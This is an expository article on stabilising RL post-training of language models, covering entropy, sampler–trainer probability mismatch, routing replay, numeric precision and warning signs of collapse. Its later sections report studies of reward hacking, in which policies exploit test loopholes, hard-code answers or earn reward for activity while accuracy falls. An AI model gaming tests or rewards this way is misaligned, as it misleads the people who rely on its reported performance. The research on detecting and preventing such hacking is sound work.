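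Too little entropy also causes problems. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that policies whose entropy collapses more severely are also worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. The collapse may eventually weaken the link between confidence and correctness that made entropy fall.

No single entropy level is right for every run. Chen's team varied how long their schedule raised entropy before lowering it. Spending 60% of training on the raising phase produced higher entropy than spending 50%, but the policy then converged too quickly and scored lower on validation problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, describes one run in which entropy stayed high while accuracy fluctuated, and others in which low entropy accompanied useful sharpening.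 In another run, Clip-Cov helped early on, but the answers then became drastically shorter. The collection recommends reading entropy together with validation results.

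## When the sampler and the trainer disagree on probabilities

A run can collapse even when its reward is sound and its entropy is healthy, because the sampler (often vLLM or SGLang) and the trainer (often Megatron or FSDP) can assign different probabilities to the same token. These differences arise because the two add up the same numbers in different orders and round along the way. The sampler may also be running an older copy of the weights.

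Most of the resulting differences in probability are tiny, but a few are not. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B had begun an answer with "The problem states". The sampler assigned the highest probability for the next token to "that", while the trainer, using the same weights, assigned 56% to a colon and a line break.

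The standard correction is an *importance weight*, the trainer's probability for a token divided by the sampler's. If the sampler gave a token 0.500 and the trainer gives it 0.505, the weight is 1.01. The weight of a whole answer is the product of its token weights, and this grows quickly with length:

| Tokens in the answer | Product if every weight is 1.01 | Typical factor if each is 1.01 or 1/1.01 at random |
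|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 10⁴³ | 2.7 |

Real errors mostly cancel, so they are closer to the last column, but a single token on which the sampler and the trainer disagree sharply can still double the product.

### A token-level stand-in for the real objective

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, asked when training on token weights is justified at all. Their team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, starts from the quantity that training should maximise, the expected reward of whole answers. Since the sampler's policy $\mu$ writes the answers and the trainer updates $\pi_\theta$, this is

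$$J^{\text{seq}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}\,R(y)\Big]$$

where $R(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. The fraction is the product from the table, and it varies too much to be usable. In practice, training software maximises a sum over tokens instead:

$$J^{\text{token}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\,R(y)\Big]$$

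To connect the two, write each token's weight as $1+\delta_t$. If every $\delta_t$ is small, products such as $\delta_1\delta_2$ are negligible, and

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}=\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

The right-hand side differs from the sum of token weights only by a constant, so both have the same gradient. The token-level objective is therefore a *first-order approximation* of the real one. The exact gradient multiplies each token's contribution by the weights of all tokens in the answer, while the approximation multiplies it only by that token's own weight.

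With three tokens and $\delta_t=0.01$, the exact product is 1.0303 and the approximation is 1.03. With 1,000 such tokens, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11. For the approximation to hold, the errors must therefore be small in total over the answer, which is much harder to achieve for long reasoning than for short replies.

The weight splits into two factors, each of which has to stay near 1:

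$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{sampler-trainer gap}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

"Old" refers to the policy's weights when it generated the answer. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.50, the trainer gives it 0.55 with the same weights, and the trainer gives it 0.66 after a few updates. The gap between sampler and trainer contributes a factor of 0.55/0.50 = 1.10, and staleness contributes 0.66/0.55 = 1.20, for a total of 1.32. PPO's clipping usually applies only to the staleness factor, so it doesn't limit the gap.

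### Models that choose among experts

Both conditions are harder to meet in a *mixture-of-experts* model. In each layer, a small router scores many subnetworks, called experts, and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last available slot, a rounding error can determine which one runs, and the layer's output may change a lot.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the sampler and the trainer send tokens to different experts. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the sampler, then passed the answers through the trainer. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The estimated KL divergence between sampler and trainer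 was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a model without experts. Tokens whose two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common as in the model without experts.

Staleness also changes the routing. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same model, a single update changed about 10% of the experts chosen for the same text. Token weights then compare the outputs of partly different networks, so $\delta_t$ can be large even after a small change to the parameters.

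### Which combinations survived

Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested their account by training a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer. Responses could run to 32,768 tokens, and each update used 1,024 of them. The sampler used 8-bit numbers and the trainer 16-bit ones, a deliberate choice to make the gap between their probabilities large. The experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total.

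The baseline was the basic policy gradient with token weights capped at 5, plus PPO-style clipping when a batch was used for several updates. *Routing replay* makes the trainer reuse recorded choices of experts. It has two versions, R2, which reuses the choices the trainer made with the old weights, and R3, which reuses the sampler's choices.

| Updates per batch | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
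| 1 | Importance weights | Stable, best scores |
| 1 | Importance weights, loss divided by answer length | Stable, lower scores |
| 1 | Importance weights + R3 | Smaller gap, no gain in scores |
| 1 | No importance weights, with or without R3 | Rapid collapse |
| 2 | Weights + clipping + R2 | Best scores |
| 2 or 4 | Weights, without clipping or without replay | Early collapse |
| 4 or 8 | Weights + clipping + R3 | Best scores |
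| 4 or 8 | Weights + clipping + R2 | Lower scores, unstable when staleness was high |

The rapid collapse of the runs without importance weights is the strongest result, because those runs had fresh rollouts and a correct reward. Their entropy dropped sharply, which could have been mistaken for ordinary entropy collapse.

The approximation does not explain every result in the table. Dividing the loss by the answer length also breaks the approximation, but that run stayed stable and only scored lower, so a biased objective evidently does not always cause a collapse. Replay also introduces bias because it trains the policy with experts that the current router might not choose. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this bias outweighs the benefit of replay when the rollouts are fresh, but that replay becomes worthwhile as they grow stale.

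Once training was stable, runs reached similar peaks whether they used one update per batch or several. Runs in which the model was first trained to imitate answers from three different models also reached similar peaks.

### Capping the weights

An exact importance weight removes the bias for each token but can make the update very noisy. If the sampler gave a token 0.02 and the trainer gives it 0.20, the token counts ten times. *Truncated importance sampling*, which Yao and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the weight $k$ with

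$$\min(k,\,C)$$

A cap of $C=2$ reduces any token weight above 2 to 2. Masking methods instead drop tokens whose weight is too high, and one of them, IcePop, also drops tokens whose weight is too low.

The evidence for truncation is mixed. In Ma's experiments, it delayed the collapse of one model from step 60 to step 105 and prevented it in another for all 180 steps. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several such corrections on Qwen3-4B-Base and found that only token-level truncation prevented collapse. With most of the others, the run collapsed later but more completely than the uncorrected run.

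A fixed cap also treats tokens unevenly. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the trainer gives a token probability $p$, its weight is

$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

where $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the trainer's odds for the token divided by the sampler's. Suppose the odds differ by a factor of three. A token with $p=0.1$ then has a weight of 2.8, and one with $p=0.99$ has a weight of only 1.02. A cap of 2 changes the unlikely token and ignores the equally large disagreement on the likely one.

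The measured size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on how confident the model was. The method therefore limits $e^{\varepsilon}$ to $1+\lambda$, which caps the weight at $1+\lambda(1-p)$. With $\lambda=1$, the caps in the example are 1.9 and 1.01. The method had the best average of those compared on three expert models and five mathematics tests, but it needs a lower limit on $1-p$. Without one, the cap for near-certain tokens was tighter than the precision of the stored probabilities, and average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

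### One ratio for the whole answer

GSPO, the method in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, gives every token in an answer the same weight, the geometric mean of the token ratios:

$$s(\theta)=\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\Big)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. It then clips whole answers instead of tokens. Because the mean stays close to 1, the limits are very tight, at 0.9997 and 1.0004. Suppose one token in an answer of 1,000 doubles in probability and the rest do not change. The mean is $2^{1/1000}$, or 1.0007, so if the answer has a positive advantage, all 1,000 tokens drop out of the update. In an answer of 2,000 tokens, the mean is 1.0003 and every token stays in.

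In the Qwen team's experiments, GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. GSPO also trained the mixture-of-experts model without routing replay, which GRPO needed to train it properly. The team used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

Why this method works is less clear. The formula compares the trainer with its own earlier version, so it corrects for staleness, not for the disagreement between sampler and trainer. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* argues that the likelihood of a whole answer is less sensitive to numerical differences, but offers this as an intuition. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the sequence weights, kept the clipping, and got nearly the same learning curves, so most of the benefit may come from the clipping. *VESPO* (2026) adds that taking the geometric mean biases the correction.

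In July 2025, the Qwen team's GSPO paper called GRPO's token-level objective ill-posed, but by December the team was defending token weights as a valid approximation under the two conditions. It also found replay essential whenever it used a batch for several updates.

*HISPO* (2026) points out that a single ratio also does not distinguish one part of an answer from another, which is a drawback for step rewards. One bad segment can push the whole answer over the clipping limit. The GSPO-token variant allows a different advantage for each token, so it can use step scores, but the tokens still share one weight.

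### Replaying the sampler's experts

With R3, the sampler returns the list of chosen experts with each token. If the sampler sent a token to experts 2 and 7, the trainer sends it there as well. The trainer still uses its own router scores to weight the two experts' outputs, so the router keeps learning.

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this halved the KL divergence between the sampler and the trainer, to about the level of a model without experts. It slowed training by 3.45%. The table gives the best average percentage score on four mathematics tests for two versions of the model. No run lasted longer than 180 steps.

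| Starting model, updates per batch | Method | Best score | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | Step 120 |
| Fine-tuned, 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | None |
| Fine-tuned, 8 | GRPO + R3 | 68.1 | None |
| Fine-tuned, 8 | GSPO + R3 | 69.0 | None |
| Fine-tuned, 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | Step 60 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 | GRPO + truncation | 66.2 | Step 105 |
| Fine-tuned, 1 | GRPO + R3 | 71.8 | None |
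| Base, 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | Step 105 |
| Base, 1 | GRPO + truncation | 69.2 | None |
| Base, 1 | GRPO + R3 | 70.7 | None |

R3 was also effective for agents that repair software over many turns. Plain GRPO collapsed after about 90 steps and solved 31.8% of the test tasks, versus 38.6% with R3.

With one update per batch, Ma's results contradict those of Zheng's team at Qwen, who found that R3 brought no gain and did not prevent collapse without importance weights. Zheng's team points to Ma's shorter runs and smaller numerical gap between sampler and trainer as possible reasons. Both differences are real, but nobody has tested which one matters.

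Developers have adopted replay regardless. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls it the most important change specific to mixture-of-experts models for stable reinforcement learning, and the training framework *Miles v0.1* (2026) supports it across multi-turn episodes. Replay does not help models without experts.

### More precise arithmetic

Most training uses a 16-bit number format called BF16, which covers a wide range but is coarse. The next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, an older format of the same size. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice in BF16, the result is 1, because each addition rounds back to 1. If it adds the two small numbers together first, the result is 1.0078. In FP16, both orders give 1.0059.

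Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, call this coarseness the root cause of the gap. Switching both programs to FP16 made the gap over whole answers about 24 times smaller. To test the effect on training, they selected 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a model trained with a sound algorithm should eventually solve nearly all of them. In BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% accuracy in one framework and 84% in another before training collapsed. Token-level truncation raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Dropping whole answers with a large gap kept training stable, and accuracy slowly reached 95%. With FP16, accuracy reached 99%, and the choice of algorithm made little difference.

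FP16 also addresses a problem that importance weights do not fix. The weights correct the gradient for the trainer's version of the policy, but users get the sampler's version. However, FP16 has a narrow range. Small gradients can round to zero, so the software has to scale up the loss before computing them, and very large models may produce numbers too big for the format.

A smaller gap does not always give a better model. *Relax* (2026) reports that FP16 cut the average difference in log-probability on Qwen3-4B from 0.0122 to 0.0016 and sped up early learning, but both runs ended with similar rewards.

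BF16 may cause a different problem when the trainer sends new weights to the sampler. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.0001 apart, but a typical update changes a weight by only about 0.000001. It may take dozens of updates in the same direction to change the rounded weight. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) claims that most updates are lost to rounding.

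### The dispute over the main cause

*Beyond Precision* argues that number formats alone do not explain the gap. In its tests, changing the precision did not prevent collapse. Reducing the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the gap small, which fixed rounding noise alone would not explain. Zhang's team suspects that noisy updates push the weights into regions where small numerical differences have large effects. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues instead that low-level code and the division of work among processors contribute as much as precision.

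The zero-mismatch experiment is the cleanest test because it compared two samplers, VeXact and vLLM, and changed nothing else. VeXact uses the same low-level code as the trainer and adds numbers in a fixed order, so its probabilities are identical to the trainer's. On Qwen3-30B-A3B with one update per batch, the vLLM run began to decline after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.57 to 0.26 and its AIME 2024 score from 0.29 to 0.07. The VeXact run reached a training reward of 0.75 and an AIME 2024 score of 0.53.

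The gap was therefore necessary for that collapse. This is compatible with the learning-rate result, because bad updates can only amplify a numerical difference that already exists. It also shows that matching the arithmetic is an alternative to higher precision, although fixing the order of addition slows generation.

The team found that training with several updates per batch could fail in two ways. In most software, the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, so the loss never uses the sampler's probabilities. With this approach, the training reward in a GRPO run on Qwen3-1.7B fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps and to nearly zero after step 1,665. Using the sampler's probabilities directly avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93. VeXact showed the same advantage with other random seeds and with a Llama model.

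### Reading the gap during a run

Engineers can log the gap between sampler and trainer as an average difference in log-probability, as a KL divergence, or as the share of tokens whose probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Averages can hide large differences on individual tokens. In one run on Qwen3-1.7B, the mean difference stayed small while single tokens differed by nearly 1.0 in log-probability, or nearly a factor of 2.7 in probability.

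The gap gives more warning of collapse in some runs than in others. Qi and colleagues saw it grow before every collapse. In the run by Ma and colleagues that collapsed at step 60, the share of extreme tokens exceeded 10% only after that step. With R3, the share stayed below 0.01%. In *Beyond Precision*, the gap and the collapse both appeared at about step 300, but the average answer had already grown from 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at about step 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the surge in length as the trigger for lowering the learning rate, which they halve at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. This kept the gap and the gradient norm stable on two models.

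When the trainer recomputes the old probabilities, the KL divergence between the new and the old policy doesn't measure the disagreement between sampler and trainer, because both sets of probabilities come from the trainer. In the Qwen3-1.7B run, it stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

Engineers can also use the gap to control the update directly, as in truncation and masking. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that the best combination, which came close to the VeXact run, capped the weights of individual tokens and rejected whole answers whose accumulated gap was too large. Rejecting answers by the gap alone worked better than rejecting them by a ratio that also included how far the policy had moved. But every rejected answer is lost as training data, and without an exact sampler for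 comparison, engineers have to find the thresholds by trial and error.

### Why a better step score does not help

The update for a token is the product of its importance weight, its advantage, and the gradient of its log-probability. A process reward changes only the advantage, so if the weight is wrong or missing, the update is still wrong even if the process reward is perfectly accurate for that step. In the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

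The mathematics runs described here rewarded correct final answers, and many collapsed anyway. A collapse under a new process reward is therefore weak evidence against that reward unless the team also logged the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities. The sudden failure in PURE, where answers became long and repetitive within a few updates, could in principle have been caused by either the process reward or this gap.

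The reward can still widen the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities. *Beyond Precision* derives an upper limit on the resulting gradient error that grows with the square of the answer's length. A step reward that encourages padding could therefore increase numerical error as well as cause reward hacking.

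## Warning signs in the logs of failed runs

An indicator is useful as an alarm only if it changes while the policy can still be recovered and stays steady in healthy runs. Otherwise, a team can miss a failure and waste the rest of the run, or stop a run that was about to improve. PURE's collapse within five updates left almost no time to react. In one RAGEN run, the spread of rewards fell 50 steps before the reward did, but it also dipped in another run that went on to improve.

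### Five readings and their thresholds

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a long series of small-budget runs, many of which failed. The book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, claims that most failing runs show signs of trouble 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. It recommends watching five readings:

| Reading | Warning sign | Suggested starting threshold |
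|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token | Steady slide from about 0.4 towards 0.05 | Below 0.10 for about ten steps |
| Reward spread | Falls towards zero | None |
| KL divergence from the reference | Sudden spike | About 0.5 |
| Gradient norm | Spikes | Clip at 1.0 |
| Format errors | Growing share of unreadable outputs | None |

Engineers use the limits on entropy and KL divergence to decide when to step in. Clipping the gradient norm at 1.0 changes the update directly, so a gradient with a norm of 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size.

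A fixed entropy floor is hard to reuse across projects. In Verma's runs, the entropy of the best search agent fell from 0.73 towards 0.64, while that of mixture-of-experts models ranged from 2.6 to 3.8. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore lose 90% of its entropy without reaching a floor of 0.10. According to the book, entropy values should not be compared across tasks, which is a reason to set the floor relative to the run's own starting value.

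Waiting ten steps before raising the alarm can also be too slow. When a 14-billion-parameter model was trained on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, its entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. If entropy fell at a constant rate, it passed 0.10 at about step 25, so the alarm would have come at about step 35, after the collapse.

Verma also found that, in a series of failed runs, the number of turns search agents took per question spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. The book suggests saving a checkpoint and intervening when the number of turns exceeds 1.5 times its usual level. But extra turns can also mean progress. One search agent began to solve some questions that require several facts as it learned to send 2.5 queries per question.

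### A reward that rose while accuracy fell

The book's clearest case of reward hacking is a 4-billion-parameter model that used a search tool to answer questions. Its reward was the sum of five parts. The model earned points for overlap between its answer and the known one (the F1 score, from 0 to 1) and for basing its answer on the retrieved text. It lost points for the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

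| Training step | Training reward | Accuracy on held-out questions | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Number of searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | About one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Answers ran into the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Length limit doubled |

The agent could collect points for good search habits without finding the right answer. Verma says reward and accuracy split at step 1,302, but the timeline shows that accuracy had already dropped by step 1,000. A held-out test therefore gave at least 300 steps' warning, far more than predicted in the book for its five readings.

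The remedy makes the other rewards depend on correctness:

$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,B$$

Here $F$ is the F1 score, $B$ combines the other four parts, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at $F=0$ to 0.73 at $F=1$. Suppose a wrong answer has $F=0$ and $B=0.6$, while a half-right answer has $F=0.5$ and $B=0$. The plain sum scores them 0.6 and 0.5, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The new formula scores them 0 and 0.5.

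Verma argues that this smooth formula keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO does not differentiate the reward. Its practical advantage over an all-or-nothing rule is that partly correct answers still earn some credit for good habits. But when $F=0$, the penalties vanish along with the bonuses, so an agent that answers wrongly is not penalised even if it searches 20 times.

According to Verma, the hacking stopped after this change. In one of four comparison runs, the plain sum replaced the new formula. The agent's performance declined but did not collapse, so adding the rewards does not always cause a collapse. With the F1 score alone, the agent sent more and more useless searches and collapsed. Switching off Clip-Cov, the entropy control, made accuracy erratic. Giving the other rewards a fixed weight, instead of one that grew with correctness, worked worst of the four.

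The size of the benefit is uncertain. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%, and the book leaves this discrepancy unresolved. All these results come from one author working with fairly small models and few repeated runs. By the book's calculation, if results typically vary by 5 percentage points from seed to seed, confirming a 5-point gain takes about 16 random seeds and confirming a 2-point gain takes about 99.

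### False alarms and missed failures

The chapter that proposes the thresholds does not count how often healthy runs cross them. The book's individual cases nevertheless show several ways in which the readings can mislead:

| Case | Reading during training | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter model, mathematics | Zero loss on 70% of steps | The model learned steadily on the other steps |
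| Software bugs, sixth version | Entropy of 0.30, steady reward | The model solved no more bugs than before |
| Different prompt templates in training and testing | No format errors | Many format errors in testing |
| GSPO with GRPO's clipping range | Gradient norm of about a million on the first step | Immediate failure |

The mathematics run would have set off an alarm based on reward spread, since in most batches the rewards were equal within every group. The model still learned something from the remaining batches.

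Verma's sixth attempt to train a model to fix software bugs failed without a warning sign in its entropy. Verma had changed one thing per version until training no longer collapsed, and entropy stayed well above the floor up to step 146. But only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The rest of the reward came from activity such as running commands and producing edits. Rewarding this activity kept the run stable but did not teach the model to repair code.

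To tell these cases apart, Verma reads the reward alongside the share of groups whose rewards are all equal and the score on a held-out test. If the reward rises while the test score falls, the engineer should stop and inspect the reward. If the reward is flat but many groups still have mixed results, it is better to wait, because the reward in these runs lagged behind the model's real ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps. If the reward and the test score are both flat and nearly all groups have equal rewards, the data or the reward needs to change.

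A small test can cause false alarms. At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points either way with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500. The search agent's 7-point drop would be hard to detect on 36 questions.

### Rewards that pile up at the extremes

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested an alarm for a training loop in which the model writes its own grading criteria. For each question, the model searches for relevant facts and turns them into a list of criteria. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share met. After each round of GRPO, the updated model writes the criteria for the next round.

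The alarm uses *reward polarisation*, the share of rewards that are either 0 or at least 0.99. If $P_n$ is the polarisation in round $n$, training should stop when

$$P_n>\max(0.15,\ 2P_{n-1})$$

On a 30-billion-parameter model, polarisation was 0.096 in the first round, 0.054 in the second and 0.195 in the third. The third value exceeded that round's limit of 0.15, so under the rule training should have stopped, but the team deliberately continued. In the fourth round, the score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7, and in the fifth, the gradient vanished and training failed. Mei and colleagues attribute the decline to accumulating distortions, since each round's criteria come from a model already shaped by the previous round's flawed rewards.

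The warning came one round before performance dropped, and the team reports the same pattern on a 14-billion-parameter model. Two models are too few to estimate how often the rule would stop a healthy run. Ignoring a warning also makes the rule more lenient, because a polarisation of 0.195 in round three raises the limit for round four to 0.39. The rule cannot be used with a simple answer check, where every reward is 0 or 1 and polarisation is always 100%.

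A drop in test scores can be a false alarm in this kind of loop. An 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning, fell from 77.5% after the first round to 74.3% after the second, then rose to 78.0% after the third. Stopping at the first drop would have missed the best result.

A slow decline may not show up in KL divergence if engineers replace the reference model with the latest checkpoint at the start of every round, because the reading returns to zero each time. As with clipping, small moves can then add up unnoticed. Mei and colleagues define their reference as the initial base model, which avoids this problem as long as they use the same one in every round. Verma advises keeping the reference fixed if its purpose is to preserve the base model's abilities. Even with a fixed reference, a high reading does not prove a decline, because a policy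 can also move far by learning the task.

### Forecasting hacking before the run

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predict before the main run begins when hacking will take over. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems that contained one of two known loopholes. One loophole let the policy write its own version of the function that runs the tests. The other let it see some of the test cases and write code that handled only those. A program earned 3 points if it passed the full tests or exploited the loophole, and 0.5 if it merely compiled.

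The *onset* of hacking is the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole. SimHack estimates it without updating a language model:

1. The policy answers each problem several times before training. This gives starting probabilities for a correct answer, a hack and any other result.
2. The simulator picks the problems that the planned run would use at that step and draws random results from their probabilities.
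3. It adjusts the probabilities for all problems, including those outside the batch, using effects learned from earlier real runs.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the end of the planned run, then simulates the whole run again to obtain a range of onset times.

The third step adds an offset to the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability and that of "other". Suppose a problem starts with 20% correct answers, 1% hacks and 79% other results. An offset of 1 for correct answers and 4 for hacks changes these to about 29%, 29% and 42%. A rare hack can become as common as honest solutions if training reinforces it more strongly.

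To test the method, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted the onset for eight training plans on the larger one. They ran each plan ten times for comparison and checked how well five of those runs predicted the other five.

| Basis of the prediction | Error in the median onset | Loss on early onsets | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|---|
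| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.079 | 0.85 |

The third column measures predictions of the step by which a fifth of the runs would have begun hacking. This prediction matters most to an engineer who wants to stop a run in time, but SimHack was barely better at it than five real runs. Its clearer strength is ranking plans by risk.

The rate of hacking before training was a poor predictor of when the onset would come, since a policy that hacked more often at the start could take longer to reach it. The onset tended to come earlier with more rollouts per problem. If a policy hacks 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing a hack, while a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Larger groups are therefore less likely to have equal rewards across all rollouts, but they also help the policy discover loopholes.

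The order of the problems also mattered. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four hand-designed curricula, then trained real models on them and on four baseline orders. With the chosen curricula, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later on average, and the rate of correct answers without hacking up to that point was 4.7% higher in relative terms. However, one baseline placed problems prone to hacking early, so the average baseline may have been easy to beat. Starting with easy problems, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because the hard problems then come late and together, when few honest solutions compete with the hack.

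The simulator can also identify problems from which hacking is likely to spread. The top-ranked problem is to count the ways to colour a grid. In one rollout, the policy's program returned hard-coded answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Such programs were initially much rarer than ordinary wrong programs that passed the visible tests, but they came to dominate training.

SimHack needs earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that recognises the hack, so it gives no warning of an unknown loophole. Delaying the onset of hacking also does not prevent it, and by the time half of the rollouts exploit the loophole, training has already rewarded many hacks.

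### Gradients confined to trusted directions

In a preliminary workshop paper, *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a measurement of weight updates to control training. (This is a different Deng from the one who led SimHack.) They subtract a model's starting weights from its current ones and find the direction that accounts for most of the change. They then compare this direction at training steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means that the direction has stayed the same.

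A clean run and a hacking run both trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, but the hacking run's prompts contained a loophole. In the clean run, the average similarity was about 0.8 in nearly all types of weight matrix. In the hacking run, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. This shows that hacking and a change of direction occur together, but not that the change comes first. With ordinary training, the reward from the loophole had levelled off near its maximum by about step 50, so the comparison at step 80 came too late to serve as a warning.

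The control begins with a short period of supervised training on clean data. The main directions of change in that period become the trusted ones, and during reinforcement learning the software replaces each gradient $G$ with

$$G'=U\Lambda U^{\top}G$$

where the columns of $U$ are the trusted directions and $\Lambda$ holds their weights, which add up to 1. Suppose two trusted directions have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a gradient has a component of 4 along each and 10 along some other direction. The update keeps components of 3 and 1 and discards the 10.

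The table shows the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole. Gradient regularisation and SAM are existing methods that favour smoother or flatter solutions.

| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
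| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The benefit may not last as long as the final column suggests. Deng and colleagues report that the runs with five and ten directions showed no hacking until step 200, while the run with one direction showed none in all 400 steps. If the stated batch size counts rollouts, one pass takes about 95 steps, so the second pass ended shortly before step 200.

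The cause of the delay is also uncertain. The method discards most of the gradient and scales down the rest, which may simply slow learning, depending on how the optimiser rescales its updates. A run with ordinary gradients and a lower learning rate would help to separate this effect from the effect of choosing particular directions. The method has so far been tried on only one model and one loophole, and Deng and colleagues propose no similarity threshold that an engineer could use as an alarm.
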